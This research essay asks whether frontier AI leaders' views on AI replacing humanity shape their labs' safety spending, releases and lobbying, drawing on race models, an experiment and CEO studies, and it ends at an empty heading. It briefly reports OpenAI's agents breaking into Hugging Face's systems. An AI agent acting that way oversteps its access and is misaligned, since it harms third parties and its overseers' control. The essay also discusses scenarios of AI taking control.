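# Do AI leaders' attitudes toward human replacement shape how their labs handle safety?

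## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

AI succession is the idea that AI systems will replace humans as the beings that control or inherit the future. A successionist thinks this would be good or acceptable, not just likely. Roboticists and computer scientists have argued about the idea for decades. It became a question about companies when founders and leaders of frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable AI models, began to take sides. The essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opens with the best-known case, a reported 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

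The claim is that a leader who would not mind AI replacing humanity has less reason to fund work to prevent it. Safety work takes researchers, computing power and time that a company could put into products. To the person who approves the budget, a safety measure is worth roughly how much it lowers the chance of losing control to AI, multiplied by how bad that loss would be, so someone who does not think the loss would be very bad will not think much spending is worthwhile. A leader who actively welcomes succession might go further and regard safety rules as an obstacle to something good. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, comes close to this view in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. He opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and, as a separate point, asks people to embrace AI as the next big step in the development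 of the universe.

This inference has a gap, though, because a successionist may still care which AIs replace humans. *Should The Future Be Human?* contrasts a galaxy full of machines that have hopes, art and political squabbles with one in which an unconscious "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI with a single pointless goal, kills everyone. The essay concludes that AIs worth ceding the future to will not appear by default, and that building them takes the same work as building AIs that people could trust with humanity's fate. A successionist who accepts this has a good reason to fund safety research. The claim applies most strongly to a leader who would be content with any AI successor.

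### Four attitudes, and three different futures

Approval is the view that succession would be good. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition". He argues that succession is inevitable because no government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time. Succession could be inevitable without being good, so Sutton offers a separate argument for approval, that the universe has moved from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and is now moving to beings that other beings design and therefore understand. Patel accepted all four points about inevitability but was still worried. He pointed out that if people expected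 the next generation of humans to be Nazis, kinship would not make them comfortable about handing over power.

Resignation is the view that succession is coming whether or not anyone likes it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the AI industry's "silent consensus". *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) quotes him as saying in a Harvard lecture, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball detests the view, so this is an opponent's account of what his colleagues think.

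An indifferent person does not care whether humans or machines inherit the future. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the view that AI should progress as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do harm. A website promoting e/acc said, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." *Should The Future Be Human?* took the line from a Business Insider article. The line is a movement's slogan and doesn't establish what any particular lab's leader believes.

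Rejection is the view that people should prevent or refuse succession. For example, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

The claim is that leaders who approve of human replacement, or are indifferent to it, see it as less bad and so spend less on preventing it. Resigned leaders might also spend little, because someone who thinks replacement is terrible but unavoidable may see no point in paying to stop it.

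Wang uses "handover" to mean people deliberately giving AI systems authority over important decisions, which does not require humans to disappear. Mills illustrates its supporters' reasoning with self-driving cars. They argue that once there is statistical evidence that the machine is the safer driver, people should drive far less. Someone can accept that reasoning for cars or drug design and still refuse to let AI govern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this distinction in a public dispute over handover in November 2026.

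Merge is the idea that humans will join with AI, through brain interfaces or close dependence, instead of competing with it. Mills notes Musk's prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". But Musk has also backed technology to amplify the brain with machine computation. *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that a merge probably would not last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess engines could beat engines alone, but after that the human added nothing. If the same happens with minds in general, a merge would be a temporary stage before succession. Sutton does not sharply separate merge from succession either, since he describes the inevitable succession as one to "digital intelligence or augmented humans".

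### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a lab does about safety. Three parts of it leave evidence that outsiders can sometimes check: investment, release decisions and lobbying.

Investment means staff and computing power. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 it dissolved the team, which had never had the resources it needed, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that catalogs corporate misconduct. The promise was a statement, while the resources the team received and its dissolution were conduct.

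A release decision is a choice to ship a model, delay it or keep it inside the company. Delay costs revenue, and shipping before the tests are finished saves time, so the timing of a model's completion, safety tests and launch can be evidence of how a lab handles safety. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that a committee of OpenAI's board has the final say over releases such as that of Astra, a model the company deployed in early September 2026. Release timing can miss models that are never released. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that employees were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. If a lab quietly shelves such a model, outsiders may never learn that it gave up the revenue.

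Lobbying means trying to shape law and policy. A letter to legislators for or against a bill is about the best evidence available, since it is signed and dated and takes a definite position. Vaguer pledges are weaker evidence. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, observes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A leader with any of the four attitudes could have signed it without giving up much.

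### Who can decide

An attitude can affect conduct only if the person who holds it has power over the company, and that power takes different legal forms.

Founders can hold power over a company through shares with extra votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4% of the total vote and his co-founder Sergey Brin with 25.3%, as of April 6, 2026. Together they have a majority, although neither is chief executive. Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance platform, lists a proposal on board oversight of AI among the shareholder proposals for that June's annual meeting. All ten failed, and Page and Brin could have defeated any of them on their own. But shareholders elect directors and vote on proposals; they do not approve model launches, and a founder can own many shares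 without ever taking part in a safety decision.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. In principle the nonprofit's mission comes first, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that is sharply critical of the company. If the Foundation were to overrule the company's board, those nine directors would be overruling a board they belong to.

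Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose financially disinterested trustees generally elect a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the design with those that keep other technology founders in charge. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders' beliefs matter much more than one would expect given the trust.

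### Other explanations for the same conduct

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut safety work because a faster rival might win, would affect a leader who dreads human replacement as much as one who welcomes it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. The company also says it will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to help build the next generation of AI.

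Financial commitments can have the same effect without a race. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with bills that large has to sell a lot of AI, whatever its founders think about humanity's future.

Law and public opinion often push the other way. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. Politicians are also watching voters, and Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their community. Staff also exert pressure. Sizov reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. A lab that competes for scarce researchers might well spend on safety partly to keep them.

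The explanation most easily confused with a leader's attitude toward replacement is the leader's belief about how likely disaster is. A leader could think human extinction the worst possible outcome and still spend little on safety because they judged it very improbable. The two are hard to separate in Sutton's case. He approves of succession, but he also thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI (*AI fear exaggerated*, Shanghai government, 2025) and expects superintelligent agents to take several decades (*Experience beats knowledge*, NUS News). If someone with his views ran a lab and neglected safety, any of those three beliefs would explain it.

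### What would show an effect

The clearest evidence would be a lab's conduct changing when its leader changes, while the market and the law stay the same. Such cases are rare because founders with controlling votes seldom leave, and boards tend to replace chief executives during a crisis or a change of strategy, when other conditions are changing too.

Sacrifices that competition does not reward would also count as evidence, such as holding back a finished model while rivals ship theirs, or backing a law that would bind one's own company. But it is hard to establish that a sacrifice went unrewarded, because a reputation for care can win over customers, recruits and regulators.

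Comparing labs helps if they are similar in size, have the same customers and face the same laws, but have leaders with opposed attitudes. Attitude is a possible explanation if those labs behave differently, and probably explains little if they don't. But the pressure on labs is never quite equal. Alphabet, for example, has an enormous advertising business to support it and OpenAI does not. There are also too few frontier labs for the comparison to give statistical confidence.

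It can be hard to tell whether a lab's safety decisions reflect its leaders' convictions, because legal duty and public relations can lead to the same decisions. For example, on September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, and he has warned of a significant risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the near term. The Foundation may have appointed him because it takes that danger seriously. But the *OpenAI Report Card* points out that OpenAI's agreement with California required one more nonprofit-only director within a year, that the deadline was about six weeks away, and that the company was facing an uproar after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

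### Why leaders' words are weak evidence

What AI leaders say in public may not reflect their attitudes, because leaders choose their words for an audience. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, takes this as an effort to calm people frightened by layoffs. Castro reports that Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing what they build. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor that is preparing to sell shares, so his accusation deserves the same suspicion. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's filing, which investors will read, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

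Even candid speakers can say different things on different occasions. Sutton called the arrival of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" before an audience in Singapore, but told Patel that succession could bring bad outcomes as well as good ones. An executive also doesn't necessarily speak for a company. OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) on its own website with a note that the views were the author's.

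Some AI leaders privately complain that talk of ceding decisions to machines feeds a public backlash, according to Mills. Professing loyalty to humanity therefore carries less risk at the moment than professing the opposite, which helps a little in judging leaders' sincerity. An open successionist is probably sincere. A leader who vows to keep humans in charge may be sincere too, but the vow alone is poor evidence of it.

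The belief may also be a product of the business. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideas spread, argues that people who build AI face a painful conflict. Most know the argument that much more powerful minds would escape human control, yet they are speeding up the arrival of those minds, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Ideas that relieve the conflict will tend to spread whether or not they are true, and successionism relieves it very well because it lets builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. The essay predicts that successionism will appeal more to people closer to the work. If this account is right, a founder who welcomes succession might well run a lab that neglects safety, but the commercial decision to build AI would have caused both.

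The essay presents a mechanism and some quotations but does not measure who came to believe what, or when. Its explanation also fits some people badly. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom it quotes, was calling future machines humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s, long before anyone could get rich from chatbots. The argument also applies to people who are not successionists. One commenter objected that much the same essay could be written about AI safety, and the essay itself lists "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) among the thoughts that ease the same discomfort. A founder who promises to protect humanity by building AI first has as much to rationalize as one who expects AI to replace humanity. In both cases, it matters whether the founder held that belief before starting the company.

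## How could a leader's attitude or competition change spending on safety?

Mathematical models of AI races combine a leader's preferences with pressure from rivals, so they help show how much a leader's attitude can matter under competition. Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

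### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety here covers anything that lowers the risk of disaster but slows the team down. A team's score is therefore c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome.

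A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a firm regards another firm's victory as 40% as bad as disaster.

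In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team gains little by skimping on safety if μ is large, because differences in capability usually decide the race. If μ is small, the teams are closely matched and one can win by cutting safety slightly.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it is or how capable its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Now suppose a team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But with n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain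 equals the cost. This gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1, two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team can then choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it chose a higher level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it. Leads are often small, so for two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds.

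### Adding an attitude toward replacement

Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a disaster the same value, 0. A leader who would accept AI replacing humanity might give it a higher value. The following illustration changes the model to let leaders differ in this way, and simplifies the race to two labs. The numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real lab.

Each leader chooses a safety level before knowing which lab is more capable. The gap between the labs' capabilities is equally likely to be anything from −m to m. A leader gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if the rival wins safely, and d if either lab causes a disaster. "Disaster" means that AI permanently takes control from people. The value of d is 0 for a leader who rejects replacement and higher for one who accepts it.

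Suppose both labs have chosen s and one considers a small cut, ε. Possible gaps cover a range of 2m, so the cut raises its chance of winning by ε/2m. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, as before, because a disaster is worth d to the leader either way. The lab would have won half the time anyway, though, and in those cases the cut turns a success worth 1 into a disaster worth d with probability ε. The cost is therefore ε(1 − d)/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives, for two like-minded leaders,

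s = m(1 − d)/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If m = 0.25 and e = 0.5, two leaders who reject replacement both choose a safety level of 0.50. Two who accept it, with d = 0.5, both choose 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

If the leaders disagree, then by the same reasoning the rejecting leader's best safety level is m/2 plus 0.75 times the rival's, and the accepting leader's is m/2 plus 0.5 times the rival's. Both conditions hold when the rejecting lab chooses 0.35 and the accepting lab chooses 0.30. The accepting lab is then a little faster and wins 60% of the time, so the winner's expected safety is 0.32.

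| Leaders | Safety with wide gaps (m = 0.25) | Safety in a tight race (m = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject replacement | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One of each | rejecting lab 0.35, accepting lab 0.30, expected winner 0.32 | rejecting lab 0.07, accepting lab 0.06, expected winner 0.06 |
| Both accept replacement | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A leader who accepts human replacement lowers a rival's safety level too. When the rival rejects replacement, the rival's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.35, even though the rival's own views haven't changed. A rejecting leader has a much smaller effect on an accepting rival, whose safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.30. One accepting leader does nearly three quarters of the damage that two would.

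A tighter race shrinks the effect of leaders' attitudes on safety. When m falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the gap between two rejecting leaders and two accepting leaders falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Safety is still half as high under accepting leaders, but an outsider with only rough evidence about the labs would struggle to tell 0.10 from 0.05. The tighter race lowers safety under rejecting leaders by 0.40, more than a change of attitude would at either value of m. Labs with opposed leaders should therefore look much alike when the race is close. This is one possible explanation for why several labs have weakened their pause pledges, which are promises to stop if a model reaches a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

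Attitudes have more effect when a lab can expect a comfortable lead. At m = 0.5, the rejecting leaders reach complete safety while the accepting leaders choose 0.5, the largest difference possible with these values of e and d. At m = 1 and above, all of them choose complete safety, because the only downside of safety in this illustration is lost speed. Real safety work also costs money. Even a lab that nobody could catch would have to decide whether to pay for it, so its leader's attitude should matter more than it does in this illustration.

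The result changes if both labs can see who is ahead. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, the front-runner then chooses a safety level of Δ(1 − d)/e, where d and e belong to the leader of the lab behind. This is the most safety the front-runner can choose without giving the other lab a reason to overtake it, so its own leader's attitude doesn't affect the level. A leader who thinks human replacement would be a catastrophe may therefore cut safety when ahead because the leader of the second-place lab doesn't share that view.

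### Acceptance looks like enmity

In the formula for like-minded leaders, safety depends on e/(1 − d). A leader with e = 0.5 and d = 0.5, who could live with AI replacing humanity, would therefore spend the same on safety as a leader with e = 1 and d = 0, who thinks replacement would be terrible but considers a rival's success just as bad. So we can't tell from low spending alone which kind of leader a lab has.

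Pro-human leaders may not run safer labs. Someone who founds a lab because they distrust a rival's intentions has a strong reason to want that rival to lose, and this enmity could cancel out whatever their concern for humanity adds to safety.

It also means that a lab's safety can improve without anyone changing their mind about humanity's future. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Bova and colleagues analyze a windfall clause, a promise by each developer to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI, which narrows the difference between winning and losing. If the winner had to give half the prize to causes that a firm considers 40% as bad as disaster, enmity would in effect fall by three eighths. In the illustration with m = 0.25, that would raise safety for two rejecting leaders from 0.50 to 0.80, a bigger change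 than the difference between rejecting and accepting replacement. But competitors might not believe the promise, since a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

### How people behaved in an artificial race

These models assume that leaders calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed people playing a race game for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

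The researchers paired participants, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 units, while Safe earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

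Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a standardized difference of 0.03), although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would play more safely at 90%. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups. Contrary to another prediction in the plan, people's appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, was unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe.

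The clearest pattern came from analyses the researchers had not planned. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This looks like the dragging-down effect in the two-lab illustration. But the evidence was weaker in the planned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs. Its estimate was less than half as large as in the closest unplanned version and fell just short of statistical significance.

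The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In the simplest version of the analysis, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more complicated version, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each person's first move (p = 0.048).

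The participants in the experiment were young adults playing for a few pounds, whereas executives have boards, investors and reputations to think about. A setback hurt only the person who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh harm to others. Willingness to gamble with one's own earnings is also different from indifference to human replacement. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. It does suggest that a person's general taste for risk may be a poor guide to how they behave in a race.

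### Why a worried leader might race anyway

Competition may explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology, even if they mean the warnings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

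If this is right, racing is weak evidence of whether a leader would mind human replacement. In the article, Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support regulation because rules for everyone would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. Lobbying is therefore harder to interpret too, since a leader who cared only about profit could have the same reason to support a safety law as one who wanted to protect humanity.

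The three economists also found that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, richer firms may be safer because they have enough resources to work on both safety and capability. So a wealthy lab may spend heavily on safety simply because it has more to spend.

### What one cautious lab can achieve

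Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down as well. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) estimates how much a joint slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper models three labs going through a takeoff period, in which AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing labs give half their computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every lab's research share to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

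If only one lab slowed to that level, its rivals would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. A leader who rejects replacement could therefore meaningfully reduce the danger alone, but most of it would remain.

Gan separates two reasons labs rush. They compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores the risk that its speed imposes on the others' businesses. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after labs have begun to count the harm to their rivals closes only 39%. The average across the two orders is 65%, so competition for the prize explains more than half of the difference. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%,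 and competition explains less than half.

More spending on safety helps less than one might expect. In Gan's model, making every lab raise safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs see less risk in going faster, so they raise capability research to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

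These figures describe a scenario, with the 75% and the 18 months taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, then adjusted the strength of competition in the model until they did, so the model can't establish that competition drives real labs. It also leaves out any view about humanity, because its labs lose only their commercial stake in a catastrophe. A leader who also cared about everyone else's loss would accept more delay than these labs do, and one who saw some good in that outcome would accept less.

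### When restraint can hold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that want only profit would slow down without government help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

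If the danger is low, both firms race. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable and both can hold to a safe pace. At levels in between, racing and restraint are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other. Both would earn more if both held to a safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a firm slightly in the lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448, a loss of only about 1.5%.

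With a margin that small, a leader's attitude could change the decision. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier to sustain if firms take any account of losses to society. A leader who rejects replacement would consider those losses, which could be enough to make slowing down worthwhile. Reputation might also matter, because rivals have less reason to expect restraint from a leader known to be comfortable with replacement. In the middle range, that doubt could be enough to start a race.

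Secrecy makes restraint harder in this game because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can cheat and build a longer lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, firms keep to the safe pace only if they would detect cheating soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose a safety level once and never respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's game is closer to how real labs behave, since labs release models repeatedly and watch their rivals closely, although they also keep some of their strongest models private.

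*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) leaves even less room for attitudes to matter. It assumes that the first side to reach AGI would gain decisive dominance over the other. Both sides would suffer in a catastrophe, so the expected loss doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first. A leader's feelings about human replacement, however strong, wouldn't affect it either. But this holds only if the leader expects the same loss from catastrophe whichever side wins. Many leaders believe they would be more careful than their rivals, so fear of catastrophe gives them a reason to reach AGI first.

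### Safety can also sell

Companies have ordinary reasons to make safe products, which a race model leaves out if it treats precautions only as a delay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, notes that buyers will pay more for safe products, accidents damage a company's reputation, and injured people can sue. Being first may also be worth less than race models assume, because later companies can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. These incentives are weak where buyers can't judge how safe a system is, or where the harm falls on people who never bought it, as most of the harm from a catastrophe would.

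Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer more caution but none wants to be cautious alone. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot from mutual caution and lose a lot if everyone is reckless. It also helps if a company loses little when others don't reciprocate, and gains little by cheating. Attitudes toward human replacement affect at least two of these conditions. A leader who could accept replacement sees less to lose if everyone is reckless, and rivals who know this have less reason to trust that leader.

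For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case, because other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development. A leader who welcomed human replacement would be an exception, and might neglect safety work that a purely commercial executive would fund because the company would lose its profits if its customers died.

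*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending to prevent many kinds of accident, but that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. It cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. It adds that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. For example, work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could count as either. A lab's total safety budget is therefore a poor guide to its leader's attitude. Spending on dangers that no customer would notice is a better guide, because the desire to increase sales does not explain it.

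In the race models, each lab is also a single decision-maker with one set of preferences, but a real chief executive has to persuade directors, investors and staff, who may have different preferences, to accept a safety budget.

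## How much do chief executives' beliefs matter at other companies?

There are too few frontier labs to study their leaders statistically, but management researchers have studied thousands of executives at other companies. Their results suggest how much a leader's values could plausibly affect a lab, and under what conditions.

Much of this research starts from upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984) argued in *Upper Echelons* that top managers' backgrounds partly predict what a company does and how well it performs. The encyclopedia entry *Upper Echelons Theory* explains that experience, values and personality affect how an executive sees a situation, so two executives can look at the same facts and choose differently. In the race models, a leader's attitude changes only how bad a disaster seems. Upper echelons theory suggests that the attitude could also change how the leader reads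 the evidence, such as whether a worrying test result looks like a reason to delay a release.

Other scholars doubted that executives have much influence, because companies resist change and face pressure to resemble one another. In 1987 Hambrick and Finkelstein tried to reconcile the two views by proposing that executives matter in proportion to their managerial discretion, the range of options open to them. An executive's values should therefore matter more where owners, markets and the law leave room to act on them.

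### Following managers from one company to another

If a company changes course under a new boss, the boss may have caused the change, or the company may have been heading that way already. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to separate these explanations by following managers who worked at more than one company. They used data on large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and included only managers who had spent at least three years at each company. Their sample covered about 600 companies and just over 500 managers, 117 of whom moved from one chief executive post to another.

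For each kind of decision, Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for the company's average, the year and the company's changing finances. They then added a separate term for each manager to see how much more of the variation this explained. On average, it raised the explained share by more than four percentage points. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 78% to 83% for research spending. Chief executives alone added only one of the five points for research spending, and finance chiefs and other senior executives added the rest. At an AI lab, too, the attitude of whoever runs research might matter as much as the chief executive's.

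Managers also seemed to take their habits from one company to the next. If a manager's first company spent one point more on research than expected, the second tended to spend about 0.65 of a point more. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the figure fell to 0.09, so most of the change came after the manager arrived.

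But boards don't hire at random. A board that wants to buy other companies may look for someone with a record of doing so, and may wait until that person arrives to start. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company strategy, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. Company policies did not change unusually sharply after these departures, though they should have if new leaders impose their own styles. They did change sharply after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues concluded that a leader's style can have an effect, but one the board expects when it makes the appointment. They also found evidence against the idea that managers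 carry a style from one employer to the next.

*Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. Jarosiewicz and Ross also randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, and the invented careers statistically explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from the statistical method. The mobility studies are weak evidence that leaders matter a great deal, although Jarosiewicz and Ross allow that a manager's style may be too complex to detect in financial statements.

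### Political values and social responsibility

Studies of corporate social responsibility are more relevant to AI labs. The term covers voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires and benefit people other than a company's owners, and much of what labs do about safety fits that definition.

*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) measured the values of 249 chief executives from their political donations in the ten years before they took the job. The timing makes it less likely that the job produced their values. Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility than companies with conservative ones, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power.

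Liberal chief executives' programs also depended less on good financial results, while conservatives cut theirs back when results were poor. An excerpt in Social Science Space (2013) calls the conservatives "fair weather supporters". This suggests checking whether a lab keeps up its safety spending when money is short, since almost any leader can afford some in a good year. Chief executives' politics also correlated with how their companies' political action committees divided money among candidates, so a leader's values may affect lobbying too.

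Researchers have since found the link between politics and social responsibility in some samples but not in others. Any effect may be small. In *CEO Values and Corporate ESG Performance*, Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of environmental and social values for the chief executives of large American companies. Companies whose chief executives scored one standard deviation higher on the index had environmental, social and governance performance ratings that were only about 2% higher.

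*Red, blue, and purple firms* uses political donations to measure the ideology of employees at Fortune 500 companies, and finds that it also predicts advances in social responsibility. The relationship appears stronger in companies that rely on highly skilled people, as AI labs do. But a leader can influence who those people are. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, found that partisan chief executives make their top teams more alike in ideology. A lab's cautious staff might restrain an indifferent founder, or they might be there because a worried founder hired them.

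### The dispute over the size of the effect

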